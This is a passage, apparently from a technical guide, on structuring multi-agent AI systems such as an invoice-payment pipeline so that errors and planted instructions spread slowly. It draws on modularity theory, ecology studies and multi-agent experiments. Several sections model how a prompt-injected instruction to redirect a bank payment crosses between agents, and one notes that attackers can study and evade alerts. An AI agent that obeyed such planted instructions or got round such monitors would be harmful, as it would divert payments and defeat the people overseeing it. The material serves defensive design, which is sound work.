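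Further isolation will not remove the 12 shared errors that the Extractors made even when working alone. The company could replace one Extractor with a different model, give it a different source, or use an ordinary program to read amounts in known formats, and then repeat the count. With only 12 such errors, the true rate could be from about 6 to 21 per 1,000, so the tester needs a larger set with plenty of difficult invoices. The tester should then weight the results by how often each kind of invoice arrives in practice.

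## Grouping agents so that most information stays within a group

A system of 60 agents has 3,540 possible links, too many for a designer to examine separately. The designer can make the job manageable by sorting the agents into modules, which are groups whose members affect each other strongly and outsiders weakly. Links inside a module can stay open, so its members can still correct one another's mistakes, and the designer can concentrate on the few links between modules. The theory behind this approach comes largely from the economist Herbert Simon.

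### The two watchmakers

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Customers phone them often, and when Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When a call interrupts him, he loses only the subassembly he is working on.

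Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of an interruption each time either watchmaker adds a part. Tempus then completes a watch in only 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ of attempts, or about 43 in a million. Hora has to complete 111 subassemblies but succeeds in 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent, of attempts. Simon multiplied three rough ratios and concluded that Tempus would need about four thousand times as long. The exact average number of steps needed to complete an assembly of *n* parts is

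(0.99<sup>−*n*</sup> − 1) / 0.01

This gives about 2.3 million steps for Tempus and 1,170 for Hora, a ratio of about 2,000. Simon's estimate is too high because it compares only the work lost to interruptions, whereas Hora spends most of his time on subassemblies that succeed. Simon warned readers not to take the number seriously, and the ratio depends heavily on the interruption rate. If the chance of interruption is 0.1 per cent per part, Tempus needs only about one and a half times as long as Hora.

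The parable shows that stable intermediate stages save a lot of work when interruptions are frequent. It doesn't show that modules should exchange little information, because Hora's finished subassemblies never disturb one another and never contain errors that could spread. For the invoice pipeline, the parable supports saving each completed record, so that the Reader doesn't have to reread the original email if the Approver crashes.

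### Fast changes inside a group, slow changes between groups

Simon uses a different example to argue for weak links between modules. A building has perfectly insulated outer walls, good insulation between its rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. At first, every cubicle has a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the temperature is almost the same throughout the building.

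Simon calls such a system nearly decomposable. Each module behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and the others affect it only in aggregate in the long run, so one thermometer per room is enough to predict how the building's temperature will change. In *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, Ando and Simon (1961) had already represented such a system mathematically as a set of independent modules plus a smaller system with one variable for each module.

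According to Courtois's *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* (1975), the accuracy of this approximation depends partly on the maximum coupling between modules. A designer therefore has to look for the strongest link between groups, because a low average can hide it. Simon also acknowledged that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, although he thought such systems were common in nature, including among living things. Barriers between AI agents, however, exist only if a designer builds them.

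### A calculation with six agents

Suppose six agents form two groups of three, and each keeps a running estimate of what a supplier normally charges. Each agent continually moves its estimate towards the others':

rate of change of *x<sub>i</sub>* = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *r<sub>ij</sub>* (*x<sub>j</sub>* − *x<sub>i</sub>*)

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is agent *i*'s estimate and *r<sub>ij</sub>* is how strongly agent *j* influences it. This coupling is 1 within a group and 0.05 between agents in different groups.

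The difference between two agents in the same group shrinks at a rate of 3 × 1 + 3 × 0.05 = 3.15. The gap between the two groups' averages shrinks at a rate of only 0.3, because the three agents in the other group pull on each agent with a combined strength of 0.15, and both groups move. If time is in hours, differences within a group halve every 13 minutes, while the gap between groups halves every 2.3 hours.

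Now suppose one agent starts with an estimate that is 600 euros too high, while the other five are correct.

| Time | First group's average error | Gap between the first agent and its group colleagues | Second group's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | €200 | €600 | €0 |
| 1 hour | €174 | €26 | €26 |
| 10 hours | €105 | €0 | €95 |

The difference in speed gives a monitor time to catch the error before most of it crosses to the other group. After an hour, the three agents in the first group nearly agree with one another, so a check inside that group would find little wrong. The monitor has to compare the two groups, which would reveal a gap of almost 150 euros.

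Stronger links between groups reduce this advantage. Raising the coupling between groups from 0.05 to 0.2 makes differences within a group shrink only three times as fast as differences between groups, down from about ten times. Weak links also add up. With 30 agents in each group and the original couplings, the gap between the groups would halve in about 14 minutes, because 30 outsiders would be influencing each agent.

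### When errors don't average out

The calculation assumes smooth averaging, in which agents adjust gradually and a single error is diluted as it spreads, so all six estimates end up only 100 euros too high. An instruction to change a bank account isn't diluted in this way. An agent that obeys it makes the whole change, and an agent that copies it accurately passes on the complete instruction.

Suppose all three agents in the first group have obeyed a planted instruction, and each of the nine links to the second group passes it on in working form at an average rate of 0.05 times an hour. The instruction would take 2.2 hours to cross on average, but it has a 36 per cent chance of crossing within the first hour. Once one agent in the second group obeys it, the faster links inside that group would spread it to the other two in about another hour. Weak links between groups therefore make an early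 crossing less likely, but do not guarantee time to respond.

Simulations of how agents settle on shared conventions also depart from the averaging model. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) had pairs of simulated agents try to agree on one of two words, using rules of behaviour extracted from four language models. After the agents settled on one word, the researchers made some of them always use the other. In the averaging model, even one agent that never changed its mind would eventually pull everyone to its position. In the simulations, the established word usually survived until the stubborn agents passed a critical share of the population, and then it usually gave way. A test with few compromised agents could therefore find no effect even though slightly more would change everyone's behaviour.

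A narrow link between agents can still pass errors on quickly. The five-field invoice form can carry a wrong amount to the next group in a second. If the company wants time to catch errors, it has to add a delay, for example by passing records to the payment agents only twice a day.

Grouping can make matters worse if the agents inside a group reinforce a bad habit. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, play six repeated games. The agents could not send messages, but each could see some of the others' past choices. They compared two tight groups joined by a bridge with three other arrangements of 40 such observation links.

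In the three games where agents could gain at the others' expense, such as by contributing little to a common fund, the two-group arrangement did worst, with a total reward 13 to 33 per cent below that of the best arrangement. In the two games that rewarded agreement, it made no significant difference. Ilami and Heydari suggest that bad behaviour took hold within each group because little corrective information passed between them, although they can't separate this from the effects of other differences between the networks.

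The results come from one small model, but they suggest sending every group in the invoice pipeline the audit results for the whole pipeline as a precaution. If the company rewards speed, a tightly linked group could start clearing invoices carelessly and keep doing it. The audit results would give each group information from outside without linking it to individual agents in other groups.

### Tabulating who needs what from whom

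Engineers use a design structure matrix to find modules. The matrix is a square table with the same list of parts along the side and the top, and each entry records how one part depends on another. The teaching slides *Tools For Innovation* (Roemer and Eppinger, 2002) point out that the matrix focuses on flows of information, whereas traditional project charts focus on flows of work. A diagram of the invoice pipeline has the same limitation as those charts, because it shows the order of the steps but leaves out much of what each agent needs to know.

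In the table below, each row shows what an agent needs from the agents named at the top. A 1 means a single result, a 2 means a short form, and a 3 means full documents or notes. The scores are illustrative. Some engineers put receivers in the columns instead, as *Reading a DSM* explains, so the designer should label the table clearly.

| Receiver | Reader | Extractor | Matcher | Checker | Approver | Payer |
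|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | – | | | | | |
| Extractor | 3 | – | | | | |
| Matcher | | 2 | – | | | |
| Checker | 3 | 3 | 1 | – | | |
| Approver | | | 3 | 1 | – | |
| Payer | | | | | 2 | – |

The next step is to cluster the table, which means reordering the agents so that the large entries fall inside groups. The method must also limit the size of the groups, because a single group containing every agent would have no entries between groups. *Clustering a DSM* gives an example in which seven people form three teams and two of the people belong to two teams each. This overlap keeps more communication inside teams without making any team much larger. With AI agents, a shared member is riskier, because it can carry a planted instruction from one group into the other.

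An orchestrator is hard to place in any group because it exchanges information with every other agent. The tool in Eclipse's *Design Structure Matrix (DSM) clustering* looks for such highly connected parts separately and calls them a bus, and they need separate attention in a security review too. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) tested systems with a star topology. In one built with the LangGraph framework, an error planted in the central agent made the whole system fail every time. Good boundaries between the other agents offer little protection if the orchestrator passes everything across them.

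Finally, the designer inspects the entries that remain between groups in the table of needs, then compares that table with a second one listing the channels that exist. If all six agents can read and write the supplier notes, every agent can affect every other, and all 30 entries in the second table are filled. Any channel that serves no recorded need is a candidate for removal. The designer also needs to update the second table while the system runs. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Loosely-Structured Software*, note that agents can choose their own tools, form temporary teams and rewrite the files that guide them, so groups fixed in advance may not last.

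### Two ways to divide the invoice pipeline

The scores in the table of needs add up to 18. The designer can compare possible groupings by how much of that total stays within groups.

| Division | Inside groups | Between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of the chain: Reader, Extractor, Matcher / Checker, Approver, Payer | 8 | 10 |
| Task needs: Reader, Extractor, Checker / Matcher, Approver, Payer | 14 | 4 |
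| Trust: Reader, Extractor / Matcher, Checker, Approver, Payer | 10 | 8 |

Of all the ways to form two groups of three, grouping the agents by the information their tasks need keeps the most needed information within a group. It puts the Checker with the Reader and the Extractor, whose emails and invoices it needs to spot fraud. Splitting the chain in the middle, the natural choice on the designer's diagram, leaves more than half of the information needs between groups.

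Grouping the agents by trust gives a different division. The Reader and the Extractor handle text from strangers, while the Approver and the Payer control money. If the Checker is grouped with the Approver and the Payer, the designer must either keep the email and the invoice from it or let an attacker's text into the group that controls payments. If it is grouped with the Reader and the Extractor, three agents see that text instead of two. Assuming, as before, that each agent has a 5 per cent chance of obeying a planted instruction, the chance that at least one does rises from about 10 to 14 per cent.

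Dividing the agents by what their tasks need looks better here, as long as the company treats the Checker as an agent that an attacker may have influenced. The Checker could stop a payment by objecting to it, but should never be able to release one by its approval alone. If the Approver also checks the bank account against a protected record, an attacker who fools the Checker could suppress a warning but could not redirect the money.

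### Dividing too finely and too coarsely

A designer will rarely find the ideal groups at the first attempt, so it matters which kind of mistake does more harm. *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2004) simulated a firm that had to make 30 yes-or-no choices. The choices formed five true modules of six, with strong dependence within each module and a little between modules. The firm had no information about these modules and divided the choices into anywhere from one to 30 equal groups.

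In each period, every group tried changing one of its choices at random and kept the change if the group's own performance improved. The firm's score was the average contribution of all 30 choices, and random choices would score about 0.5. After 100 periods, firms with the correct five groups averaged 0.680, and those with a single group averaged 0.663. Firms with 30 groups fluctuated between 0.565 and 0.575. Small mistakes in grouping did little harm, since firms with three or six groups did not do significantly worse than firms with five.

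The single group was mainly slow, because it tried only one change per period. By the thousandth period, it had reached 0.685. The 30 groups had a more lasting problem, because one group's improvement repeatedly undid another's. Each group kept changes that helped its own choice and ignored the harm to others.

The result reversed when firms stopped making these small changes and only copied whole groups of choices from one another. Dividing too finely then did less harm than dividing too coarsely, because copying a large group was more likely to bring bad choices along with good ones. When firms did both, too many groups again did more harm than too few. Ethiraj and Levinthal therefore advise designers who are unsure to err towards larger groups.

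Experience with agents offers some support for that advice. Anthropic recommends dividing work by the context each part needs, and warns against giving successive phases of the same job to different agents. In one of its experiments, agents with separate planning, coding, testing and reviewing roles used more tokens on coordination than on the work. The invoice pipeline is mostly divided by phase, so the company might do better to merge the Reader with the Extractor, which already see the same outside text.

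Larger groups also have a drawback when one agent has to carry a long history. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, argue that splitting a long task helps once shorter contexts prevent more errors than handoffs introduce. They tested this on ledger reconciliation, with a new agent taking over every five transactions. They measured the two effects separately and used the results to predict that splitting would start to help at ten transactions. The split system did perform better at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, but they tested no shorter ledgers and used only one model.

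Neither the simulated firm nor the ledger task included an attacker, so neither tested protection against one, which is the main benefit of a boundary in the invoice pipeline. Merging the Checker with the Approver would remove a handoff, but it would also let a stranger's email reach an agent that can approve payments. The company can use large groups for agents with similar authority and exposure to outside input, but it should keep the boundary around the Approver and the Payer even if the extra handoff causes some errors.

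## Deciding how tight the boundaries should be: evidence from biology

The company now has a boundary around the Approver and the Payer, but it still has to decide how much information may cross it and whether that amount should change during an attack. Biologists have studied a similar choice in animals, whose contact with other groups can bring both help and disease.

### What a boundary stops and what it costs

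Gilarranz, Rayfield and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Network Modularity on the Spread of Perturbation Impact*, kept springtails, which are tiny soil animals, in a network of small habitats. The habitats were grouped into modules, with more passages within each module than between modules. The researchers then removed most of the animals from one habitat and counted those in the others. In highly modular networks, the damage stayed within the disturbed module.

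Distance alone might explain this, because habitats in other modules tend to be further away. *Networks on the workbench* (2014), the same team's earlier report on the work, compared habitats the same number of steps from the damaged one. Those in the damaged habitat's module held fewer animals than those outside it, so the boundary itself gave some protection.

In a mathematical model of the system, more modular networks held fewer animals in total when there was no disturbance, but even a small local disturbance was enough for the protection to offset this loss. In the 2014 report on the live animals, total numbers showed no trend with modularity. The evidence that modularity protects against disturbances is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reduces total numbers.

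A five-year field experiment found similar protection. In *Modularity Buffers the Spread of Spatial Perturbations in Macroalgal Networks*, Mintrone, Rindi and colleagues (2025) arranged seaweed plots on an Italian shore into three networks, each with three modules of five plots. They cleared four plots in each central module, and a low algal turf invaded. The plot left intact in that module ended up with significantly more turf than comparable plots in the neighbouring modules. All three networks were modular, so the comparison with other layouts comes from a simulation, in which the affected area was 30 to 60 per cent larger in random networks than in modular ones.

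Links can also keep a damaged group alive. *Corridor quality buffers extinction under extreme droughts in experimental metapopulations* (Li, Memmott and Clements, 2023) reports an experiment on the same species of springtail, using 60 sets of four habitats joined by moist or dry corridors. Under the mildest drought, moist corridors extended survival by about two weeks, or 16 per cent. Some of that benefit may have come from the extra moist living space. The researchers also did not assign the habitats to treatments at random, so the populations differed from the start.

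Separation doesn't always harm a population. When Govindan and Swihart (2012), in *Experimental Beetle Metapopulations Respond Positively to Dynamic Landscapes and Reduced Connectivity*, varied the connections between patches of flour beetles, the less connected patches held more adults. These studies support having a boundary in the invoice pipeline, but they can't show how much harm it would do there. The company has to measure that by planting mistakes.

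### Putting a price on each link

In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) investigated why modules evolve. They simulated the evolution of small networks whose task was to detect whether the left and right halves of an eight-pixel grid both contained certain patterns. In one treatment, the most accurate networks had the most offspring. In the other, selection also favoured networks with fewer and shorter connections, although this criterion counted only a quarter of the time.

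After 25,000 generations, the networks penalized for connections were much more modular. Their median score on *Q*, which measures how far links inside modules exceed the number expected by chance, was 0.42, compared with 0.18 for networks without the penalty. The left and right inputs fell into separate modules in 56 per cent of runs with the penalty and in none without it.

Selecting for performance alone did not produce modular networks because non-modular networks could also answer perfectly. Among the perfect networks, however, those with the least wiring were modular. The two halves of the grid can be judged separately, so most connections between them add wiring without improving the answer.

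The connection cost also improved performance. The median network answered every question correctly with the cost and 98 per cent without it. When the researchers changed the question from whether both halves contained a pattern to whether either did, networks with the cost adapted in a median of 3 generations, compared with 65 for the others. A follow-up paper, *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015), found that a connection cost also led modules to form inside larger modules.

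Removing connections at random didn't have this effect. Clune and colleagues made mutations ten times as likely to delete a connection as to add one, and the networks still did not become modular. A designer should therefore avoid cutting a fixed share of links across the board, and instead make each link justify its price:

net value of a link = value of the mistakes it helps catch − expected loss from what it spreads − running cost

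The main experiment penalized longer connections more heavily. The nearest equivalent in the invoice pipeline is to put the largest penalty on links from agents that read strangers' emails to agents that control money.

If the company prices links too highly, it may separate agents that need to pool their evidence, such as those looking for a fraud split across four invoices. The connection cost raised modularity even on a task that needed information from all eight pixels at once, although by less. Modules can also arise in other ways. Earlier simulations produced them without a connection cost by repeatedly changing the goal, and *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* found that random disturbances could strengthen the trend in simulated gene networks.

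### When modules don't make a system more stable

Ecologists have argued since the 1970s that modules should help a community of species recover from small shocks. Grilli, Rogers and Allesina (2016), in *Modularity and stability in ecological communities*, tested this mathematically. They described a community by a table *M*, in which each entry gives the effect of one species on another. Small departures from equilibrium, *x*, then change at the rate

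d*x*/d*t* = *Mx*

The departures die out only if every eigenvalue of *M* has a negative real part. An eigenvalue gives the rate at which one pattern of disturbance grows or shrinks, so the largest real part shows how much the species would have to restrain their own growth to keep the community stable. Grilli and colleagues compared this value between 1,000-species communities with two modules and communities with the same interactions arranged at random.

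Modules made the community moderately more stable only when the two groups were similar in size and species harmed one another on average. When the average effect was zero or positive, modules made no difference if the groups were equal in size and made the community less stable if they were unequal. In simulated food webs, where larger species ate smaller ones, the benefit nearly vanished.

An example with agents illustrates the result for unequal groups. Suppose 100 agents reinforce one another's judgements, and each hears from 20 others, which makes 2,000 links. A designer splits them into groups of 75 and 25 and moves all the links inside the groups, with the same density in each. Every agent in the larger group now hears from about 24 others, so the reinforcement there is 20 per cent stronger. With two groups of 50, each agent would still hear from 20.

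This doesn't contradict the springtail experiment, which measured how far damage travelled, not whether a community returned to equilibrium. The extra reinforcement also arises only because the designer moved the links instead of deleting them. If the company closes a link between groups, it should be wary of replacing it with one inside a group, because a densely linked group can reinforce its own bad habits, as Ilami and Heydari's small agents may have done.

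### Ant colonies that tighten on warning

The boundaries in these studies stayed fixed, but some animals change theirs when a threat appears. *Social network plasticity decreases disease transmission in a eusocial insect* (Stroeymeyt, Grasse and colleagues, 2018) tracked every physical contact in 22 colonies of black garden ants. Even in healthy colonies, contacts were more modular than in randomised networks. The foragers, the ants most likely to bring disease home, had relatively few contacts with the queen and the nurses that tend the young.

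In 11 colonies, the researchers exposed a tenth of the workers, all foragers, to the spores of a deadly fungus. Foragers in the other 11 colonies received a harmless liquid. The researchers resumed tracking two hours later and continued for a day. The spores need one to two days to penetrate an ant's body, so any change in behaviour was a response to exposure, not a symptom of illness.

The exposed colonies became more modular, and contact between foragers and nurses fell. Both exposed and untreated foragers spent more time outside and kept further from the rest of the colony, while the nurses moved the young deeper into the nest. After a day, the queens and nurses carried fewer spores than the untreated foragers. In another 11 exposed colonies the researchers followed for nine days, every queen survived, and more untreated foragers than nurses died.

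To estimate how much the change in behaviour helped, Stroeymeyt and colleagues simulated how spores would spread through each colony's contacts as they were before and after exposure. The new pattern made a heavy dose less likely for queens and nurses, the colony's most valuable members, but had no detectable effect on that risk for untreated foragers. This estimate depends on the simulation, because the researchers had no exposed colonies that failed to react.

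The ants also did not cut every contact. *Identification of effective spreaders in contact networks using dynamical influence* reanalysed the data and found that some infected ants still had fairly long contacts with others, although the queen was clearly separated from the carriers. *The Mechanisms of Social Immunity Against Fungal Infections in Eusocial Insects*, a review, describes nurses moving the young after a danger signal somehow reached them from the contaminated foragers. How the ants detect the fungus remains unclear.

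Other species respond differently. *Infection-induced behavioural changes reduce connectivity and the potential for disease spread* reports that wild mice injected with a substance that makes them act ill had less contact with others, but relations among the rest of the group did not change. *Honey bees increase social distancing when facing the ectoparasite Varroa destructor* reports no difference in overall cohesion between small groups of bees with and without mites. In one ant species without queens, *Immune challenges increase network centrality in a queenless ant* found that immune-challenged ants became more central in the social network. Grooming might help to explain this, because it removes infectious particles from a nestmate but also exposes the groomer.

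The ants therefore show that tightening boundaries after a warning can work, but the pattern isn't universal in nature. The mice suggest a milder response, in which the company isolates only the suspect agent.

### Where the comparison with disease breaks down

A planted instruction resembles a fungus in that it spreads from one agent to another through ordinary contact, and agents that deal with outsiders usually encounter it first. Corrections also have a rough counterpart in biology, since the corridors that spread damage can also bring rescuers. But an animal can't let a rescuer through a corridor while keeping disease out. A company has more control, because it can let the Checker stop a payment without letting it send the Approver any text.

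Dose matters much more for ants than for AI agents. A light dose of spores doesn't harm an ant and can even immunise it, so spreading the spores thinly helps the colony. But one complete copy of a planted instruction may be enough to control an agent. The false memories that Peigné and colleagues used as vaccines are closer to immunisation, but a designer has to write them.

Agents also have much less time to respond than the ants, which had at least a day before the spores could penetrate. An instruction can cross the whole pipeline in seconds, so an alert is useful only alongside a delay, such as the twice-daily batches suggested earlier.

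The largest difference is that an attacker, unlike a fungus infecting a colony, can study the alarm. An attacker who learns what sets off the company's alert can avoid it, or set it off every week until the staff start ignoring it. The most important protections, such as the Approver's check of bank accounts against the protected record, should therefore stay on all the time.

### Normal and alert settings for the invoice pipeline

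Suppose the Checker can attach a written reason to each objection it sends to the Approver. The reasons save staff 100 euros' worth of work a week, but they also let a planted instruction travel from the Reader to the Payer in three hops, through the Checker and the Approver. At the earlier rate of 0.3 per hop, 2.7 per cent of the instructions that the Reader obeys would get through to the Payer. If a diverted payment costs 10,000 euros and no other safeguard stops it, the link costs an average of 270 euros for each instruction the Reader obeys.

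If the Reader obeys ten such instructions a year, the expected loss is about 52 euros a week, and the written reasons are worth keeping. During an attack in which it obeys one a week, the expected loss rises to 270 euros a week, and the company should block the reasons. The expected loss equals the cost of blocking them when the Reader obeys about one instruction every 19 days. The company would therefore lose more by keeping the link always open or always closed than by closing it only during attacks.

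| Part of the pipeline | Normal | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| Reader, Extractor and Checker | Keep their context from one invoice to the next | Start afresh for each invoice |
| Checker to Approver | Objection with a written reason | Objection only |
| Supplier notes | Agents can read and add notes | Agents can only read the last clean copy |
| Payments | Two batches a day | A person releases each payment |

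As in the ant colony, the alert mainly separates the agents that read outside text from those that control money. The Checker still sees the email and the invoice, and its objections still reach the Approver, so the company keeps much of its error correction, though staff have more work.

The alert should start when there is evidence that an instruction has crossed the boundary. One suspicious email should not trigger it, because strangers can send as many as they like. In the normal setting, the company responds to such an email by holding the invoice and restarting only the Reader. Gilarranz (2020), in *Generic Emergence of Modularity in Spatial Networks*, calls the places that link modules "sentinel nodes", because a disturbance moving between modules reaches them before the rest of the module. In one simulated landscape, they made up only 22 per cent of the network, so watching them took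 much less effort than watching the whole network.

In the pipeline, the Matcher and the Approver are the first agents across the boundary, and the supplier notes offer a way around it. An ordinary program, which no agent can change, should switch on the alert if any of these happens:

- An instruction from an outside document appears in the Matcher's or the Approver's output, or in the supplier notes.
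- The bank accounts on invoices from two suppliers differ from the protected record on the same day.
- The logs show that the Reader has obeyed two planted instructions within a month, which is above the break-even rate.

Only a person should be able to return the pipeline to normal, after finding the source, restoring the notes from a clean copy and restarting every agent. Every agent needs restarting because subagents can keep an instruction that their parent no longer has. A harmless code word planted in the Reader's input should then fail to cross the boundary in repeated trials. While the alert lasts, someone should also review it daily, because honest suppliers will be waiting to be paid.

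## Choosing how many agents each agent hears from

Links inside a group can stay open, but an agent may not need all of them. Suppose the company replaces the Checker with six Checkers that all judge whether the same invoice is fraudulent. Each could hear from any number of the others, from none to all five.

In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) work out when a network can meet two requirements. Each agent must hear from enough others to be accurate, but from few enough that a mistake does not multiply.

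### How an error spreads and stops

Their model follows one false claim, such as a report that a supplier has changed its bank account. At any moment, each agent is in one of four states:

- An unaware agent has not received the claim.
- An exposed agent has received it but has not repeated it.
- A spreading agent states it, uses it or passes it on as true.
- A corrected agent has rejected it and still has the evidence against it.

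The states depend on what an agent writes, so a tester can assign them from the logs. An exposed agent either adopts the claim and starts spreading it, or rejects it and becomes corrected. A spreading agent becomes corrected if it rejects the claim. An unaware agent can become corrected before it is exposed, for example by reading the protected bank record. If a corrected agent loses the evidence, perhaps because someone clears its context, it becomes unaware again.

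The spread factor is the average number of further agents to which one agent holding an error passes it. If every agent has the same number of links, it is

spread factor = *q* × *τ* × *k*

Suppose each agent exchanges messages with *k* colleagues. An agent that is spreading an error exposes each colleague to it *τ* times on average before being corrected, and each exposure has probability *q* of turning the colleague into a spreader. The error tends to die out if *kqτ* is below 1 and to multiply, at least at first, if it is above 1.

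A company can therefore reduce the spread without removing links. Correcting agents in half the time halves *τ*. Checking a claim before repeating it lowers *q*, as does giving agents the correct facts in advance.

### The fewest links that give enough accuracy

Niu and colleagues calculate accuracy separately. In their calculation, each agent takes a majority vote among its own answer and those of the *k* agents it hears from, and settles ties at random. They assume that the answers are independent and all have the same chance of being right.

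Suppose each of the six Checkers is right 80 per cent of the time on its own, and the company wants each to be right at least 94 per cent of the time after the vote. The table shows each Checker's accuracy after the vote, and the spread factor if *q* × *τ* is 0.2 or 0.3 per link.

| Colleagues each Checker hears from | Accuracy after the vote | Spread factor at 0.2 per link | Spread factor at 0.3 per link |
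|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 80.0% | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 89.6% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 89.6% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 94.2% | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 94.2% | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Each Checker needs to hear from at least four colleagues. A fifth doesn't improve accuracy, because it makes the number of votes even, which allows ties. At a rate of 0.2 per link, four colleagues give a spread factor of 0.8 and five give 1.0, which is not below the limit, so only four works. The company could arrange the Checkers in a circle and let each hear from everyone except the one opposite. At 0.3 per link, four colleagues give 1.2, so no network meets both requirements. If a check before repeating stopped a third of the errors, the rate would fall from 0.3 to 0.2 and the four-colleague network would work again.

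The general result is a theorem. If *k*<sub>min</sub> is the smallest number of colleagues that gives enough accuracy, a network in which everyone has *k* colleagues meets both requirements when

*k*<sub>min</sub> ≤ *k* < 1 / (*qτ*)

If *k*<sub>min</sub> is at least 1 / (*qτ*), no arrangement of links can keep the spread factor below 1, even one that gives some agents more colleagues than others. The spread factor is at least *qτ* times the average number of links per agent, and that average can't be lower than the minimum every agent needs.

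Errors spread faster when some agents have more links than others. In a star of six agents, the average agent has only 1.67 colleagues, but the central agent can pass an error to five others, and each of them can pass it back. Over two steps the error multiplies by 5 × (*qτ*)², which is about 2.24 × *qτ* per step. The star therefore spreads errors faster than a ring, in which every agent has two colleagues.

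Niu and colleagues illustrate the theorem with 32 agents that are each right 65 per cent of the time, a target of 90 per cent and a *τ* of 0.12. Each agent needs at least 16 colleagues to reach the target. If one exposure in six leads to adoption, even a full mesh stays below the limit. If one in three does, each agent can have between 16 and 24 colleagues. If two in three do, no network meets both the target and the limit. By the same formula, the minimum falls to eight colleagues for agents that are right 70 per cent of the time and to four for agents that are right 80 per cent of the time.

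Chance affects whether an error takes hold or dies out, so the limit of 1 is not a sharp cutoff. Niu and colleagues ran 21,000 simulations with 32 agents and counted an outbreak whenever at least seven agents spread the claim. When one exposure in three led to adoption, outbreaks occurred in 4.6 per cent of runs with 16 links per agent, where the spread factor was 0.64, and in 19.6 per cent of runs with 30 links, where it was 1.20.

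A more serious weakness of the accuracy calculation is that it assumes independent errors. If the Checkers shared one outcome half the time, as in the earlier example of correlated votes, their accuracy could never exceed 90 per cent, no matter how many colleagues each heard from.

The two requirements also conflict only when each agent has to combine the answers itself. If the company can use an ordinary program to count the six Checkers' verdicts, the result will be right 94.2 per cent of the time, the same as a Checker with five colleagues. No Checker would need to read another's verdict, so the company would get this accuracy without the spread. Links are still useful when agents hold different evidence or must act on their own conclusions.

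### When each sender has a fixed budget

So far, each new link has carried as much as the existing ones. Niu and colleagues also consider a sender that divides a fixed total budget among the agents it sends to. If a Checker's total is 0.8, it passes on 0.2 over each of four links or 0.16 over each of five. The spread factor is 0.8 either way, so there is no longer an upper limit on the number of links. If the total were 1.2, removing links would not bring the factor below 1.

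Under a fixed budget, the number of colleagues each agent had still affected how often outbreaks occurred in the simulations. At a constant spread factor of 1.2, the share of runs with an outbreak varied from 15.8 to 28.2 per cent.

The right calculation depends on how the agents communicate. When an agent posts to a shared forum, every reader gets the whole message, so each additional reader adds to the spread. An agent that may send only two messages per invoice can't send more when it has more potential readers. Copying text takes a sender almost no effort, so most systems will probably behave like the forum unless the designer sets a limit. A limit would also reduce how many correct answers get through, which the accuracy calculation doesn't account for.

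### The experiment with Grok

Niu and colleagues tested the effect of extra links between six copies of grok-4.3, an xAI model. The agents answered 36 invented questions, each with two possible answers. Each agent's prompt listed the reliability of its own source, which ranged from 0.74 to 0.90, and listed a reliability of 0.80 for every false report from a colleague. The researchers planted a false answer in one agent and counted how many of its direct colleagues adopted it. On 12 of the questions, they let the error spread until it stopped.

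| Colleagues per agent | Direct colleagues who adopted the error | Share of direct colleagues | Share of the other five agents eventually affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 33.3% | 20.0% |
| 4 | 1.333 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 1.667 | 33.3% | 33.3% |

More links led to more adoptions because more agents saw the error, while the chance that each of them adopted it stayed the same. That chance followed from the design. In all 420 decisions, the model chose whichever source had the higher stated reliability. Two of the six agents had sources below 0.80, so a third of the agents would adopt the error if they saw it. The final column stops at 33.3 per cent because, with four links, the error had already reached every agent that would adopt it.

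Niu and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment tested how well a model follows instructions, and that it gave no evidence of an "interior empirical optimum", a best number of links between the extremes. The experiment measured how errors spread but not how much the links improved accuracy, so it could hardly have found one. The argument for a middle range therefore depends on the theorem and its assumptions.

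### Tests that favour a moderate number of links

In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured both effects. They tested six GPT-3.5 agents with different roles on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. They started with a fully connected network and removed links at random until only a chain remained.

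On 500 questions that the group had answered correctly, the researchers made one agent give a wrong answer and checked whether the group's answer became wrong. On another 500 that the group had got wrong, they gave one agent the right answer and checked whether the group recovered. A planted error had up to 19 per cent less influence in the chain than in the full network, but a planted correct answer had 10.5 per cent more influence in the full network than in the chain. These percentages come from a score that gives less weight to agents with many links, so they are not shares of questions. When no answer was planted, accuracy was highest with a moderate number of links.

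The random network's advantage was small in later tests with GPT-4o. It averaged 85.3 per cent across six benchmarks, compared with 84.5 for a chain and 82.2 for a complete network. It beat the chain, the tree and the complete network on only three of the six. The chain did best on grade-school maths, and the complete network did best on another set of arithmetic problems.

The result also reversed when Shen and colleagues planted a malicious prompt in one agent. Accuracy then fell by up to 11.8 per cent in chains and trees. In a chain, each agent depends on the one before it, so if one in the middle is compromised, those after it have no other source. Having few links can limit how far an error spreads but still leave some agents very exposed to it.

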